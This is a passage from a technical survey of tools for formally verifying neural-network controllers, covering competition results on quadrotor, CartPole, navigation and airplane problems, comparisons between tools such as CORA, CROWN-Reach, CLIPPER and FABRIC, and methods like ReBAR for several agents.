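The estimate assumes that a box takes no more computation with two quadrotors than with one, which is optimistic. With cubic Taylor models, for example, the tool would start with 12 uncertain variables instead of six and 24 polynomials instead of 12, so the number of coefficients would rise from about 1,000 to about 11,000. The quadrotors might also need finer splitting, because each network would receive additional uncertain inputs.

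Different computers can work on different boxes, so adding hardware would shorten the calculation. With 100 servers like the competition's, the calculation for two quadrotors would take about ten hours instead of 41 days. But a third quadrotor would multiply the number of boxes by 1,024 again, and the calculation would then take about 115 years on one server and more than a year on 100.

A tool that doesn't need to split would avoid this growth. CORA's developers mention splitting for the navigation problem but not for the quadrotor, so CORA may scale better to two vehicles than CROWN-Reach. CORA would still have to keep its sets tight with twice as many variables and two networks, and no competition result shows whether it can.

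### CartPole and the number of control steps

The CartPole problem, in which a network balances a pole on a moving cart, has only four state variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. Yet the tools have had less success with it than with the quadrotor. It has 500 control steps, ten times as many as the quadrotor.

CORA verified CartPole only after its developers cut the radius of the initial set to 40% in every dimension, which left about 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the volume. The calculation took 227 s, almost seven times as long as the quadrotor's, although CORA spent less time on each step (0.45 s against 0.67 s). CROWN-Reach returned "unknown", as NNV did in 2024 and 2025, and JuliaReach has no entry.

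The number of steps can matter a lot because errors can compound. If each step made the computed set 1% wider than it should be, and these errors multiplied, the set would be 1.6 times its correct width after 50 steps and 145 times after 500. Real errors don't grow this regularly. A good controller pulls nearby paths together, which can offset some of the growth, but only if the tool's sets are precise enough to capture the effect.

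GoTube's result fits this explanation. In 2024 it was the only tool to verify the full CartPole problem, which it did in 40 s at 90% confidence. Its developers say it does not accumulate over-approximation errors from one time step to the next.

But the number of steps may not be the only reason. Between 8 and 10 s, the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's rate of rotation must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The position and angle can start up to 0.1 away, so their ranges have to shrink by a factor of 100. The quadrotor's altitude range has to shrink by a factor of less than seven. A computed set that is slightly too wide could therefore pass the quadrotor's test and fail CartPole's. The competition has not varied the control frequency while keeping the target fixed, so its results cannot separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the tighter target.

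By contrast, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified one version of the problem about a cart with a rotating weight in 2026. Like CartPole, it has four state variables. It runs for 20 s, twice as long as CartPole, but its network acts only once a second. JuliaReach had to split the initial set into 240 boxes, and CROWN-Reach into 12.

Dimension alone is not a reliable guide to difficulty, because a tool that handles one vehicle well may fail on a smaller system with different equations of motion. CORA was the fastest tool on the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables. The double pendulum has only four, but CORA returned "unknown" for one of its two versions, which runs for 20 control steps. CROWN-Reach verified that version with 225 boxes in 67 s, and JuliaReach verified it with 72 boxes in 825 s.

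### Disproving the airplane's property

The airplane also has 12 state variables, and its network controls three forces and three turning moments. For 2 s, the airplane must keep its sideways position within 1 m of zero and each of its three angles within 1 radian (about 57 degrees). Its three velocity components and three angles can each start anywhere between 0 and 1, so some starting states are already at the angle limit.

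CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each falsified this property in less than 7 s in 2026, and NNV took 36 s in 2025. When JuliaReach's developers started every uncertain variable at its highest value, the airplane left the permitted range of sideways positions within seven control steps.

Falsification is easier than proof because the tool can start from a single point, so it does not need to split the initial set and the computed sets stay small. The airplane results therefore do not show that the tools could prove a 12-variable airplane safe if it had a better controller. CROWN-Reach, for example, disproved the airplane's property in 6 s but took almost an hour to prove the quadrotor's, although both have 12 state variables.

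A tool searching for a collision among ten drones would have the same advantage, because it can simulate all ten from one starting state without considering every combination of their starting positions. Falsifying a property quickly for many agents would therefore be weak evidence of how many agents a proof could cover.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

The navigation problem tests whether training can make a network easier to verify. A robot starts near (3, 3) and must avoid a square obstacle and be in a square goal region around (0, 0) after 6 s. Its network acts every 0.2 s, so there are 30 control steps.

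The problem comes with two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The developers trained the standard network by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states. To train the robust network, they represented uncertainty about each state as a set and adjusted the weights using the whole set.

CORA took 412 s to verify the standard network, about 180 times as long as the 2.3 s it took to verify the robust one. It also needed repeated splitting for the standard network, which it had failed to verify in 2024. CROWN-Reach used 640 boxes for the standard network and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach and NNV have verified only the robust network.

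The training method comes from CORA's developers, so it might suit their tool especially well. That could explain part of CORA's very large gain, but not the improvement in the other tools, which represent sets differently.

Training helps because it can reduce how strongly a network's output varies across a set of similar states. In the wall example, the speed changes by 0.5 m/s for every metre of distance, and the crude tool's range widens from 2 m to 3 m in the first step. At 0.1 m/s per metre, the range would widen to only 2.2 m. The tool would add less surplus at each step and could cover more steps before its result became useless.

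A network that hardly responds to distance is easy to bound but may not stop the vehicle in time. Training therefore has to reduce unnecessary variation while keeping the reactions the task requires.

In 2024, GoTube took 5 s for each of the two navigation networks. The equal times suggest that the robot's actual behaviour is not much harder to analyse with the standard network. The other tools' difficulty seems to come mainly from how their over-approximations grow.

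A network trained to be more robust can still fail its specification. In the double pendulum problem, the tools falsified the property for the network labelled "more robust", while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the "less robust" one. The two networks had to satisfy different properties, so the results are not directly comparable.

For a swarm, such training could reduce the work per vehicle and perhaps the number of boxes for each pair. If robust training reduced the quadrotor's 1,024 boxes to 40, two interacting quadrotors would need 1,600 boxes instead of about a million. No competition result shows whether such a large reduction is possible for a quadrotor. The developer would also have to plan for verification before training the network, because a verification tool cannot change a finished network's weights without changing the controller.

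### Network size with and without a loop

All the networks in the competition are small. Sasaki and colleagues report a maximum of 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and call the architectures "fairly simple". No controller takes more inputs or sends more control signals than the airplane's, which takes 12 and sends six. The organisers gave the same maximum network size in 2024 and 2025, so the tools have become faster without having to handle larger networks.

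Much larger networks appear in VNN-COMP, a separate yearly competition for verifying neural networks on their own, with no vehicle and usually no control loop. A typical problem is to check whether an image classifier gives the same answer for every small change to a picture. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems, some of which involve control.

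| VNN-COMP 2025 problem | Task | Parameters | Input dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | classifying images | 138 million | about 150,000 |
| LinearizeNN | steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 |
| ACAS Xu | advising aircraft which way to turn | 13,000 | 5 |
| cersyve | certifying the safety of control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| LSNC-ReLU | certifying the stability of a quadrotor in a plane | 275 | 6 |

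If the ARCH quadrotor's network takes all 12 state variables as inputs, it has about 9,300 parameters (the weights and other numbers that training adjusts), so VGGNet16 is almost 15,000 times as large. However, organisers entered these networks as problems to attempt, and a tool does not necessarily solve every problem it attempts. The VGGNet16 problems also vary in difficulty, with some changing a single pixel and others changing all of them.

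The control networks in VNN-COMP are much closer in size to those in ARCH. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 neurons in six layers. The tools must answer 186 questions about them, within 116 s each. In the original work on ACAS Xu, some of these questions took days to answer, and runs on others never finished.

In a typical VNN-COMP problem, the tool starts from an exact description of the input set and passes it through the network once. In the ARCH quadrotor problem, the tool has to analyse the network 50 times and calculate the quadrotor's motion between those analyses, with errors carrying over from step to step.

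CROWN-Reach shows that modelling the vehicle's motion, rather than analysing the network, can be the bottleneck. The tool builds on alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2025. Its developers say the network analysis can run on graphics processors and scale to very large networks, while the Taylor models for the vehicle's motion run on ordinary processors. A faster network verifier would therefore speed up only part of the calculation.

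The 1,000-neuron ceiling is also a limit of the chosen problems, and nobody has shown in the competition that the tools fail just above it. A larger network could be easy to verify if its output changed little over the initial set. But two of the tools have never verified the standard navigation network, which has only 128 hidden neurons.

The cersyve problems in VNN-COMP handle long horizons by checking whether the system can leave a set of safe states, rather than by following a vehicle for many steps. If every state in the set leads only to other states in the set, a system that starts there stays safe indefinitely. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the developers combine the controller, the system's motion and the safety conditions into one network, which a tool can analyse without repeating the control loop.

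This removes the limit on the number of control steps but not the one on dimension. The proof has to cover the whole bounded state space instead of a small initial set, and the nine cersyve systems have only two to six state variables. LSNC-ReLU applies a similar idea to a quadrotor moving in a plane, with six variables. It replaces the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so a proof applies to that approximation. Extending the proof to the quadrotor itself would also require a bound on the approximation error.

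## What the tool developers report in their own papers

Like the competition, the developers' own papers cover problems with one neural-controlled agent and at most 12 state variables. They also include experiments on what limits a single tool, and direct comparisons between tools. These comparisons may be unreliable, because a tool can do worse when developers of a rival tool run it.

### The largest closed-loop cases

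Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) use a version of adaptive cruise control as the main closed-loop example in *NNV*. A network with five layers of 20 neurons drives the rear car for 50 control steps while the front car brakes with a constant command of −5 m/s², compared with −2 m/s² in the competition. They tried two models of the cars. On the first, which is linear and advances in steps of 0.1 s, NNV took 9.6 s to prove the rear car safe if the front car started at 29 to 30 m/s, but the safety property failed if the front car started below 27 m/s. On the second, which is continuous and adds a small friction term, the property failed at every starting speed they tried.

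Tran and colleagues call that result surprising. By their equations, friction at 30 m/s changes a car's steady acceleration by only about 0.045 m/s². They attribute the failures to training the network on the linear model. A proof for a simplified vehicle may therefore not hold for a slightly more realistic one.

The much larger networks that Tran and colleagues mention, with more than 100 million parameters, are image classifiers with no vehicle attached.

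The largest case in *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) is a single quadrotor with 12 state variables. The tool computed the quadrotor's reachable sets for 50 control steps in 1,271 s. Verisig 2.0, which also uses Taylor models, took more than five hours for the first three steps, and its error intervals reached 10¹⁵ in the fourth. NNV ran out of memory in the first step. Later tools solved the same problem faster, with POLAR-Express, the successor to POLAR, taking 529 s in 2023 and CORA taking 33 s in the 2026 competition.

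CORA's developers tested their method on problems that other groups had published. Kochdumper and colleagues report that it was significantly faster than every other tool on all but two. They formulate the task for one network controlling one system. In the competition, CORA's and JuliaReach's developers have both handled systems with up to 12 state variables, again with one vehicle.

| Tool | Case | Vehicles present | Neural-controlled | State variables | Neurons | Control steps | Time |
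|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV, 2020 | cruise control, linear model | 2 | 1 | 6 | 100 | 50 | 9.6 s |
| POLAR, 2021 | quadrotor | 1 | 1 | 12 | 192 | 50 | 1,271 s |
| POLAR-Express, 2023 | quadrotor | 1 | 1 | 12 | 192 | 50 | 529 s |
| CORA, 2026 competition | quadrotor | 1 | 1 | 12 | 192 | 50 | 33 s |
| JuliaReach, 2026 competition | quadrotor, smaller initial set | 1 | 1 | 12 | 192 | 50 | 10 s |

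The times come from different computers, so they give only a rough idea of progress.

### What limited POLAR on the quadrotor

Huang and colleagues varied the width of the initial set while keeping the quadrotor and its network the same. The table shows their results with polynomials of degree 4. The last column is the width of the error interval for the altitude after 50 steps.

| Starting range of the six uncertain variables | Time | Error interval (m) |
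|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 270 s | 0.00006 |
| ±0.1 | 304 s | 0.00019 |
| ±0.2 | 396 s | 0.00081 |
| ±0.4 | 1,271 s | 0.037 |

The last doubling of the range made the error interval about 45 times as wide. At ±0.4, the error interval takes up almost a third of the 0.12 m target range. POLAR was therefore close to its limit on this problem, even though the run succeeded. With polynomials of degree 2 or 3, it could not complete the 50 steps from ±0.4.

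The degree matters when adding a second vehicle. Going from one quadrotor to two that react to each other would multiply the number of coefficients by about 17 at degree 4, compared with about 11 at degree 3.

Network size caused much less trouble. Huang and colleagues tried networks with two to five layers of 64 to 200 neurons each, and POLAR verified the quadrotor with all of them. But they used the ±0.05 range for this experiment, and its volume is about 262,000 times smaller than that of the ±0.4 range. The experiment therefore does not show that POLAR could verify a large network with a wide initial set.

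POLAR-Express gained most of its speed on the quadrotor by running on several processor threads. Wang and colleagues report that 12 threads cut the time for analysing the network from 809 to 317 s. The extra threads work only on the network, so analysing the quadrotor's motion still took about 200 s, and speeding up the network analysis further could not bring the total below that.

### A comparison of seven tools

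Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools. Their main table covers 29 problems, of which 25 are small systems with two to four state variables. Verisig 2.0 and RINO accept only networks with smooth activation functions, so only 17 of the problems are open to them. Wang and colleagues give no result for CORA and JuliaReach on one problem. Below, "settled" means that a tool proved or disproved the property.

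| Tool | Problems settled | Cruise control | Attitude control | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 29 of 29 | verified, 2.8 s | verified, 8.6 s | verified, 529 s |
| CORA | 25 of 28 | verified, 3.7 s | verified, 1.9 s | unknown (unsound sets) |
| Verisig 2.0 | 13 of 17 | verified, 1,980 s | unknown | unknown |
| RINO | 12 of 17 | verified, 10.1 s | verified, 121 s | crashed |
| JuliaReach | 18 of 28 | unknown | verified, 19.9 s | unknown |
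| alpha-beta-CROWN with Flow* | 2 of 29 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| NNV | 0 of 29 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The cruise control problem in the table differs from the competition problem of the same name, which NNV and JuliaReach both verified, so the results need not conflict. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the competition's network as five layers of 20 ReLU neurons. Wang and colleagues used three layers of 20 neurons with the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, and took the initial set from an earlier tool paper. Both versions have six state variables and 50 steps, but a tool's result on one does not predict its result on the other. For example, NNV's star sets suit ReLU networks particularly well.

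Attitude control and the quadrotor allow a better check of Wang and colleagues' results for rival tools, because the competition used the same network layout, initial set and number of steps as they did. The competition results matched theirs for both JuliaReach, which verified attitude control but not the full quadrotor problem, and NNV, which verified neither.

Wang and colleagues found that the sets CORA computed for the quadrotor did not contain some simulated paths. Such sets are not over-approximations, so a proof based on them would be invalid. CORA's developers nevertheless verified the quadrotor in the competition. The error could have been in the version of CORA that Wang and colleagues used or in how they set up the problem, and their paper does not identify the cause.

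The poor result for alpha-beta-CROWN is also misleading. Wang and colleagues built a simple baseline by joining this network verifier to Flow*, a tool for the vehicle's motion, and the combination failed on the quadrotor after three steps. CROWN-Reach consists of the same two components, and its developers used it in the competition to verify both attitude control and the quadrotor, with splitting for the quadrotor. Much of the difference therefore comes from how each team combined and used the components.

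### Why results from rivals' runs can mislead

Every tool has settings that trade precision against time, and its developers know them best. Wang and colleagues say they tuned each tool for each problem and reported the best result they could find. That is a reasonable effort, but an "unknown" result may only mean that they missed a better setting.

Even repeated runs by the same group can differ widely. Wang and colleagues state that single-threaded POLAR-Express is identical to POLAR for networks without ReLU neurons. Yet POLAR took 194 s on attitude control in Huang and colleagues' main table, while POLAR-Express took 10.6 s on one thread. Both papers describe a six-core 2.2 GHz computer with 16 GB of memory. If the method is the same, the 18-fold difference must come from the settings or other parts of the code. Results for Verisig 2.0 also varied. In 2021 it completed three steps of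 the quadrotor problem in just over five hours, but in 2023 it failed after almost five hours while still computing the first step.

By default, JuliaReach runs each calculation twice and reports only the second run's time. Wang and colleagues reported the first run's time, and got 16 to 21 s for each of the 24 small problems for which they give a JuliaReach result, although the systems differ considerably. They found that most of this time went to memory allocation. These times are a poor guide to how JuliaReach's running time grows with the size of the problem.

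Kochdumper and colleagues avoided tuning other groups' tools by using only published results for which the tools' developers had chosen the settings. This is fairer to the other tools, but it limits the comparison to problems the developers chose to publish, so any failures they left out are missing from it.

The choice of problem can change a result even more than the settings. POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach all verified a spacecraft docking problem in Wang and colleagues' comparison, for 120 control steps. The competition's docking problem has only 40 steps, but no tool has ever verified it in full, including POLAR in 2022. The longer problem is easier in other respects:

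| | Wang and colleagues | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position, each axis | 24 to 26 m | 70 to 106 m |
| Starting velocity, each axis | exactly −0.138 m/s | −0.28 to 0.28 m/s |
| Smallest margin below the speed limit at the start | 0.075 m/s | under 0.01 m/s |
| Network | 2 layers of 64 neurons | 2 layers of 256 neurons |

A summary that reported only "docking, verified for 120 steps" would suggest that the competition's problem had been easy for years.

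Omitted failures are harder to document because there is no published record of them. Huang and colleagues report success on every problem in their comparison, as do Wang and colleagues for POLAR-Express. These results don't show where the tools stop working, but Huang and colleagues' experiment with the initial set is more useful for this because it includes the settings that failed.

A developer's own paper tends to show a tool at its best, while a rival's paper may make it look more limited than it is. Neither kind of paper reports tests of these tools on several neural-controlled agents, so there are no figures for that case.

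### CLIPPER and the unrolled loop

CLIPPER, the method in *Closing the Loop*, treats all the control steps as one calculation. It copies the network and the equations of motion for every step and connects the copies in a chain, which is called unrolling the loop. In the earlier wall example, a single formula linking the starting distance to the distance after two steps gave the exact range, while computing a separate range at each step gave a much wider one.

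Real networks and vehicles can't be reduced to such a simple formula, so CLIPPER encloses each nonlinear part between linear lower and upper bounds, then passes these bounds along the chain. To save time, it starts with a separate box for each step and analyses several steps together only where the boxes are too loose.

If the bounds are still inconclusive, CLIPPER divides the problem in two and checks each part (branch-and-bound). It can split the range of a starting state, the range of a state at some later step, or the input range of a single neuron. It chooses the split that it estimates would tighten the bounds most. CLIPPER stops when it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

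Splitting at later steps is the main novelty, since other verifiers usually split only the starting states. With 96 parts in each case, later splitting reduced the volume of the final sets by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 on the unicycle and attitude control problems.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 competition. The table shows the ones with vehicles. The times for the airplane, whose property is false, are for computing reachable sets.

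| Problem | State variables | CLIPPER | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 0.5 s | 60 s | inconclusive | 10 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 s | inconclusive | 2.4 s | 20 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79 s | 13 s | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Navigation, standard network | 4 | 865 s | 265 s | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Navigation, robust network | 4 | 106 s | 7.4 s | inconclusive | inconclusive |
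| Airplane | 12 | 15 s | inconclusive | inconclusive | 61 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |

CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 instances, and CORA handled 8. CLIPPER's gains were largest over two older methods that also encode the whole problem for an optimisation program, and it ran 3.5 to 1,000 times faster than they did.

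The other tools again look weaker here than in the competition, probably mainly because Akinwande and colleagues changed the problems. In the competition, CORA's developers verified attitude control and the quadrotor, and CROWN-Reach's developers verified five problems that the table lists as inconclusive. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with a formula that calculates the next state by multiplying the current rate of change by the length of the step and adding the result to the current state. They warn that a tool's performance in continuous time does not automatically carry over. The change also narrows CLIPPER's own proofs, which cover only the states this formula produces at each step and not the motion in between.

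Akinwande and colleagues report that they first ran CORA with a single group of settings, then found that its developers tune it for each problem. Tuning it this way made CORA's sets smaller but changed no verdicts. On cruise control, they had to use a less precise setting than CORA's developers recommend, because the recommended one made CORA crash. They also had to modify CROWN-Reach's source code because it has no mode for motion in discrete steps.

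CLIPPER can split neurons but never did so on any competition problem, which supports the view that the vehicle's motion can be harder to bound than the network. In the first pass on the unicycle, only seven of the network's 500 neurons had inputs that could be either positive or negative.

CLIPPER made less progress on a test with a much larger network, in which a car must use camera images to brake for a stationary obstacle. The state consists only of distance and speed. An earlier method had divided the possible states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER's developers settled 1,116 of those, but 1,105 of them needed only a simple argument about braking distance, with no analysis of the network.

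The competition instances and the braking test each have one neural-controlled agent. The method does not exclude problems with several agents, because several networks side by side can count as one larger network. But Akinwande and colleagues did not try such a problem, and CLIPPER failed even on a single quadrotor.

### FABRIC and backward sets

Another way to limit the growth of errors is to compute fewer steps forwards, as Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) do in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. FABRIC computes reachable sets forwards from the initial set for most of the steps, then works backwards from the goal or the unsafe region for the rest.

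To prove that a vehicle avoids the unsafe region, FABRIC computes a backward set that over-approximates the states from which the vehicle could enter that region during the remaining steps. The forward sets must not overlap the unsafe region, and the last one must not overlap the backward set either. To prove that a vehicle reaches its goal, FABRIC computes an under-approximation, a set containing only states from which the vehicle is certain to reach the goal. The last forward set must lie entirely inside it.

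In the wall example, suppose the vehicle must stay more than 1 m from the wall. Working forwards with plain ranges, the crude tool could prove this for two steps but not for three. Working backwards helps because the network stops the vehicle at 2 m, so it can be within 1 m of the wall after a step only if it was already that close before. The backward set therefore never grows beyond 1 m. The forward range after two steps lies outside that set, so the vehicle is safe at the third step and every later one.

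Akinwande, Katz and colleagues tested FABRIC on three single-agent systems from the competition, with newly trained networks of different sizes. They compared it with their earlier forward method. The figures below are for the largest network for each system.

| System | State variables | Steps forwards + backwards | Forward method alone | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
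| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 15 + 5 | 3.3 s | 17 s | 8.9 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

On the unicycle, FABRIC checked a single property up to 7.6 times faster than the forward method. But FABRIC needs a separate run for each property, while the forward method checks both in one run. For both properties together, FABRIC is 3.7 times faster on the unicycle but takes about twice as long as the forward method on attitude control.

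The baseline was also slow. In the CLIPPER comparison, the same forward method took 3,941 s on the competition's unicycle problem, while CORA took 13 s. These times are not directly comparable with FABRIC's because its networks are different, but a large gain over this baseline does not show that FABRIC is the fastest tool.

FABRIC's developers did not test it on several agents, where the backward sets would be particularly hard to compute. FABRIC's better-performing variants find states that are certain to reach the goal by testing sample points, and the number of points needed to cover a space grows quickly with its dimension. An older method that samples the whole state space found no usable set for attitude control with up to 50 million points. FABRIC succeeded by sampling a much smaller region, but still took about an hour and a half to compute the set for five steps. That was for one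 vehicle with six state variables, half as many as a quadrotor has.

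## Methods written for several neural-controlled agents

A few research groups have written methods for systems with several neural-controlled agents. The two largest tests involve nine road vehicles and ten simulated agents, but the nine-vehicle test lasts half a second and includes no safety property, and the ten agents had no training in avoiding each other. Other groups use model checking, which determines whether a system satisfies a logical formula about its behaviour over time. Their tests have two to seven agents.

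### One program per agent and per face

Gates and colleagues compute each agent's separate box by solving semidefinite programs, which optimise a quantity while keeping a quadratic expression from going negative. They adapted this technique from Reach-SDP, an earlier method for one neural-controlled system, and describe their work as the first to deal explicitly with reachable sets for several agents with neural controllers.

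The technique expresses everything known about a control step in linear and quadratic terms. For example, a ReLU neuron with input x and output y satisfies y² = xy, because y is either zero or equal to x. If x lies between −1 and 1, then 1 − x² is never negative. These two facts are enough to prove that y cannot exceed 1, because

1 − y = ½(1 − x²) + (xy − y²) + ½(x − y)² + ½(1 − y)².

On the right-hand side, the first term is never negative for the permitted x, the second is zero for a ReLU neuron, and the last two are squares. The solver searches for weights (here ½ and 1) that make such an argument work, and for the smallest bound that any weights can prove. For one control step of a whole system, the calculation runs as follows:

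1. Merge the agent's networks into a single network that takes in the agent's own state and its neighbours' states. Two extra layers of ReLU neurons represent the limits on the control input.
2. Use the current boxes of the agent and its neighbours as the range of inputs.
3. Choose one face of the agent's next box, such as its highest possible speed, and solve a semidefinite program for the tightest bound.
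4. Repeat this for the other faces. A vehicle with three state variables has six faces and therefore needs six programs.
5. Do the same for every other agent, then begin the next control step from the new boxes.

The method can also allow for errors in the equations of motion. If the true equations lie between several known versions, the solver has to find weights that work for all of those versions, and the bound holds for every mixture of them. Gates and colleagues allowed for an error of 1% in either direction, which made the computed sets larger.

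### The nine-vehicle platoon

In the main test, nine vehicles drive in a line at about 20 m/s, and each tries to keep a fixed distance from the one in front. The first vehicle follows an imaginary leader moving at a set speed. Each vehicle has a neural network with two hidden layers of 15 neurons. Gates and colleagues trained the network to imitate a conventional controller that plans several steps ahead. At the start, each gap can be off by up to 0.1 m and each speed by up to 0.05 m/s. The leader's set speed then drops by 2 m/s, and the calculation covers five control steps of 0.1 s.

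Gates and colleagues timed their method against Reach-SDP, which treats the whole platoon as one system, for up to five vehicles.

| Vehicles | Separate programs for each vehicle | Platoon as one system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 s | 4.01 s | 1 |
| 2 | 7.04 s | 75.39 s | 11 |
| 3 | 11.60 s | 562.94 s | 49 |
| 4 | 14.17 s | 3,636.62 s | 257 |
| 5 | 20.82 s | 41,025.05 s | 1,970 |

For five vehicles, the calculation took 20.8 s with separate programs and more than 11 hours with the joint system. Both approaches solve 30 programs per control step in this case, so the difference in time comes from the size of each program. Each program's matrix has a row for every input and every neuron, so it has about 40 rows for one vehicle and its neighbour and about 175 for five vehicles together. At roughly 4 s per vehicle, nine vehicles would take less than 40 s with separate programs.

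The vehicles in the test interact less than one would expect from their number. In one control step, a vehicle can influence only the vehicle directly behind it. After five steps, a vehicle's state depends on its own starting state and those of at most five vehicles ahead. The drop in the set speed can have reached only the first five vehicles by then, so the last four have not yet had to react.

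The short horizon also makes collisions easy to avoid. The controllers can accelerate or brake at no more than 5 m/s². If one vehicle braked fully while the next accelerated fully, the gap between them would shrink by about 1.3 m in half a second. Vehicles that start more than about 1.5 m apart could not collide in that time, whatever network controlled them. Gates and colleagues compared the computed sets with simulated paths instead of stating a minimum gap to prove.

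Their second test covers four areas of an electricity grid instead of vehicles. It runs for three steps of 1 s, with networks of two layers of 10 neurons. Some areas have two neighbours, and the areas differ from each other, so the method does not require identical agents in a line. However, it only works with linear equations of motion, so it would have to be extended to handle the ARCH quadrotor.

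### Why forward sets fail when agents can pass on either side

Unlike vehicles in a line, drones can pass each other. Suppose an agent moves towards a second agent that is standing still. Depending on where the first agent started, its network steers it past the second, 2 m to the left or right. A convex set that contains both routes also contains the space between them, where the second agent is. A tool that uses convex sets therefore cannot rule out a collision, even if no path leads to one.

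Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes helps only partly. In most boxes, all starting states lead to the same side, but a box on the dividing line still contains states that lead to each side. CORA's polynomial zonotopes can bend inwards, so they might fit around the second agent, but nobody has reported testing this.

*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* reports this problem with forward sets computed for a moving agent and a stationary one. Its method, ReBAR (short for relative backward reachability), therefore works backwards from the collision. Both safe routes then stay outside the computed set, because neither leads to a collision.

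ReBAR does its backward calculation using only the position of one agent relative to the other. A backward calculation in fixed coordinates would not help, because if both agents can be anywhere, they can collide anywhere, and the backward set would fill the whole area.

### How ReBAR computes and uses its backward sets

ReBAR encloses each backward set in a polygon and computes one side (or facet) at a time. For each side, it solves a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each ReLU neuron that could be either off or on has one such variable, set to 0 or 1, so the program represents both networks exactly. It finds the most extreme relative position, in the direction of that side, from which the agents would collide one step later.

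Each agent's network receives the states of all agents, so ReBAR has to account for the influence of third parties. It allows each of them to be anywhere in the permitted area, which makes the polygon larger.

If the polygon lies entirely inside the collision set, the two agents are safe indefinitely. The proof is by induction over time. If the agents are not colliding at step k, their relative position is outside the collision set and therefore outside the polygon. The polygon contains every position that leads to a collision one step later, so the agents are not colliding at step k + 1 either. The proof extends to a larger group if every pair passes this test.

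This proof covers any length of time, and it needs only one backward step, so errors do not build up. But the condition is hard to meet. A vehicle that takes longer than one control step to stop might start just outside the collision set while moving towards the other vehicle, and it would then fail the test however good its network was.

If a pair fails, the agents can still use the polygon for checks during operation. Each check allows for measurement error. It takes about 1.4 ms because it no longer involves the networks. ReBAR can also go back several steps by using each polygon as the collision set for the next calculation, which gives an earlier warning.

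### ReBAR's tests with two and ten agents

ReBAR's developers proved one system safe for unlimited time, but one of its two agents is stationary, so only the other can react.

In their main test, both agents move. Each has a radius of 0.5 and a network that sets its velocity directly. The developers trained these networks on a million examples to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, an established collision avoidance rule, until they matched it closely. The measured positions can be wrong by up to 0.5, the same as an agent's radius.

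This pair failed the test. The polygon extended beyond the collision set, especially where the second agent was to the lower right of the first. From there, the agents' paths to their goals cross. Simulations confirmed that some of these positions lead to collisions, so the failure was not just due to over-approximation. A network can therefore copy a collision avoidance rule with very little average error and still cause collisions.

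ReBAR proved that the pair was safe for one step from some starting ranges. In one example, each agent could start anywhere in a square with sides of 1, and the squares were at least 1.5 apart horizontally. Calculating the polygon took 11 s, or about 10 s in a variant where the networks set the acceleration instead of the velocity.

The test with up to ten agents used larger networks, with two layers of 20 neurons. ReBAR's developers measured the time per pair for each group size.

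| Agents | Pairs | Time per pair | All pairs in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 202 s | 3 min |
| 4 | 6 | 218 s | 22 min |
| 6 | 15 | 265 s | 1.1 h |
| 8 | 28 | 251 s | 2.0 h |
| 10 | 45 | 322 s | 4.0 h |

The time per pair rises by only 60% from two agents to ten, because each program contains two networks regardless of the group's size. With ten agents, 45 pairs at 322 s each take about four hours in sequence, or a little over five minutes on 45 computers in parallel.

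Larger networks could cause more difficulty than additional agents, because every extra switch can double the number of combinations. Two networks with 40 neurons each have up to 80 switches, while two of the ARCH quadrotor's networks would have up to 384.

The ten-agent test shows how long the calculation takes but does not prove safety. The developers had trained the agents to follow a fixed pattern of directions rather than to avoid each other, so ReBAR found unsafe regions, as expected. Agents that avoid each other might produce smaller polygons, but the two-agent test shows that even a trained pair can fail.

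ReBAR also requires linear equations of motion, and its proofs cover only the moments at which the controller acts. In the main two-agent test, an agent can move a distance equal to its own diameter along each axis in one step. Two agents could therefore clip each other between steps without being in the collision set at any moment the tool checks.

### Two aircraft that both use neural networks

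In the ARCH VerticalCAS problem, only one aircraft has a neural collision avoidance system, and the other holds its course. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020), Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues gave both aircraft such a system. Each aircraft has nine networks, each with seven hidden layers of 45 neurons. That is 315 neurons per network, compared with 100 in the ARCH version. The pilots again choose from the accelerations that each advisory permits.

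Their tool, VenMAS, translates the networks, the pilots' options and the aircraft's motion into mixed-integer programs. The translation is exact, so the results apply to the networks themselves. The initial states cover a narrow range, with both climb rates fixed and the difference in altitude varying by only 4 ft. The aircraft also start less than 100 ft apart vertically, so they must separate vertically in the 25 s before they lose horizontal separation.

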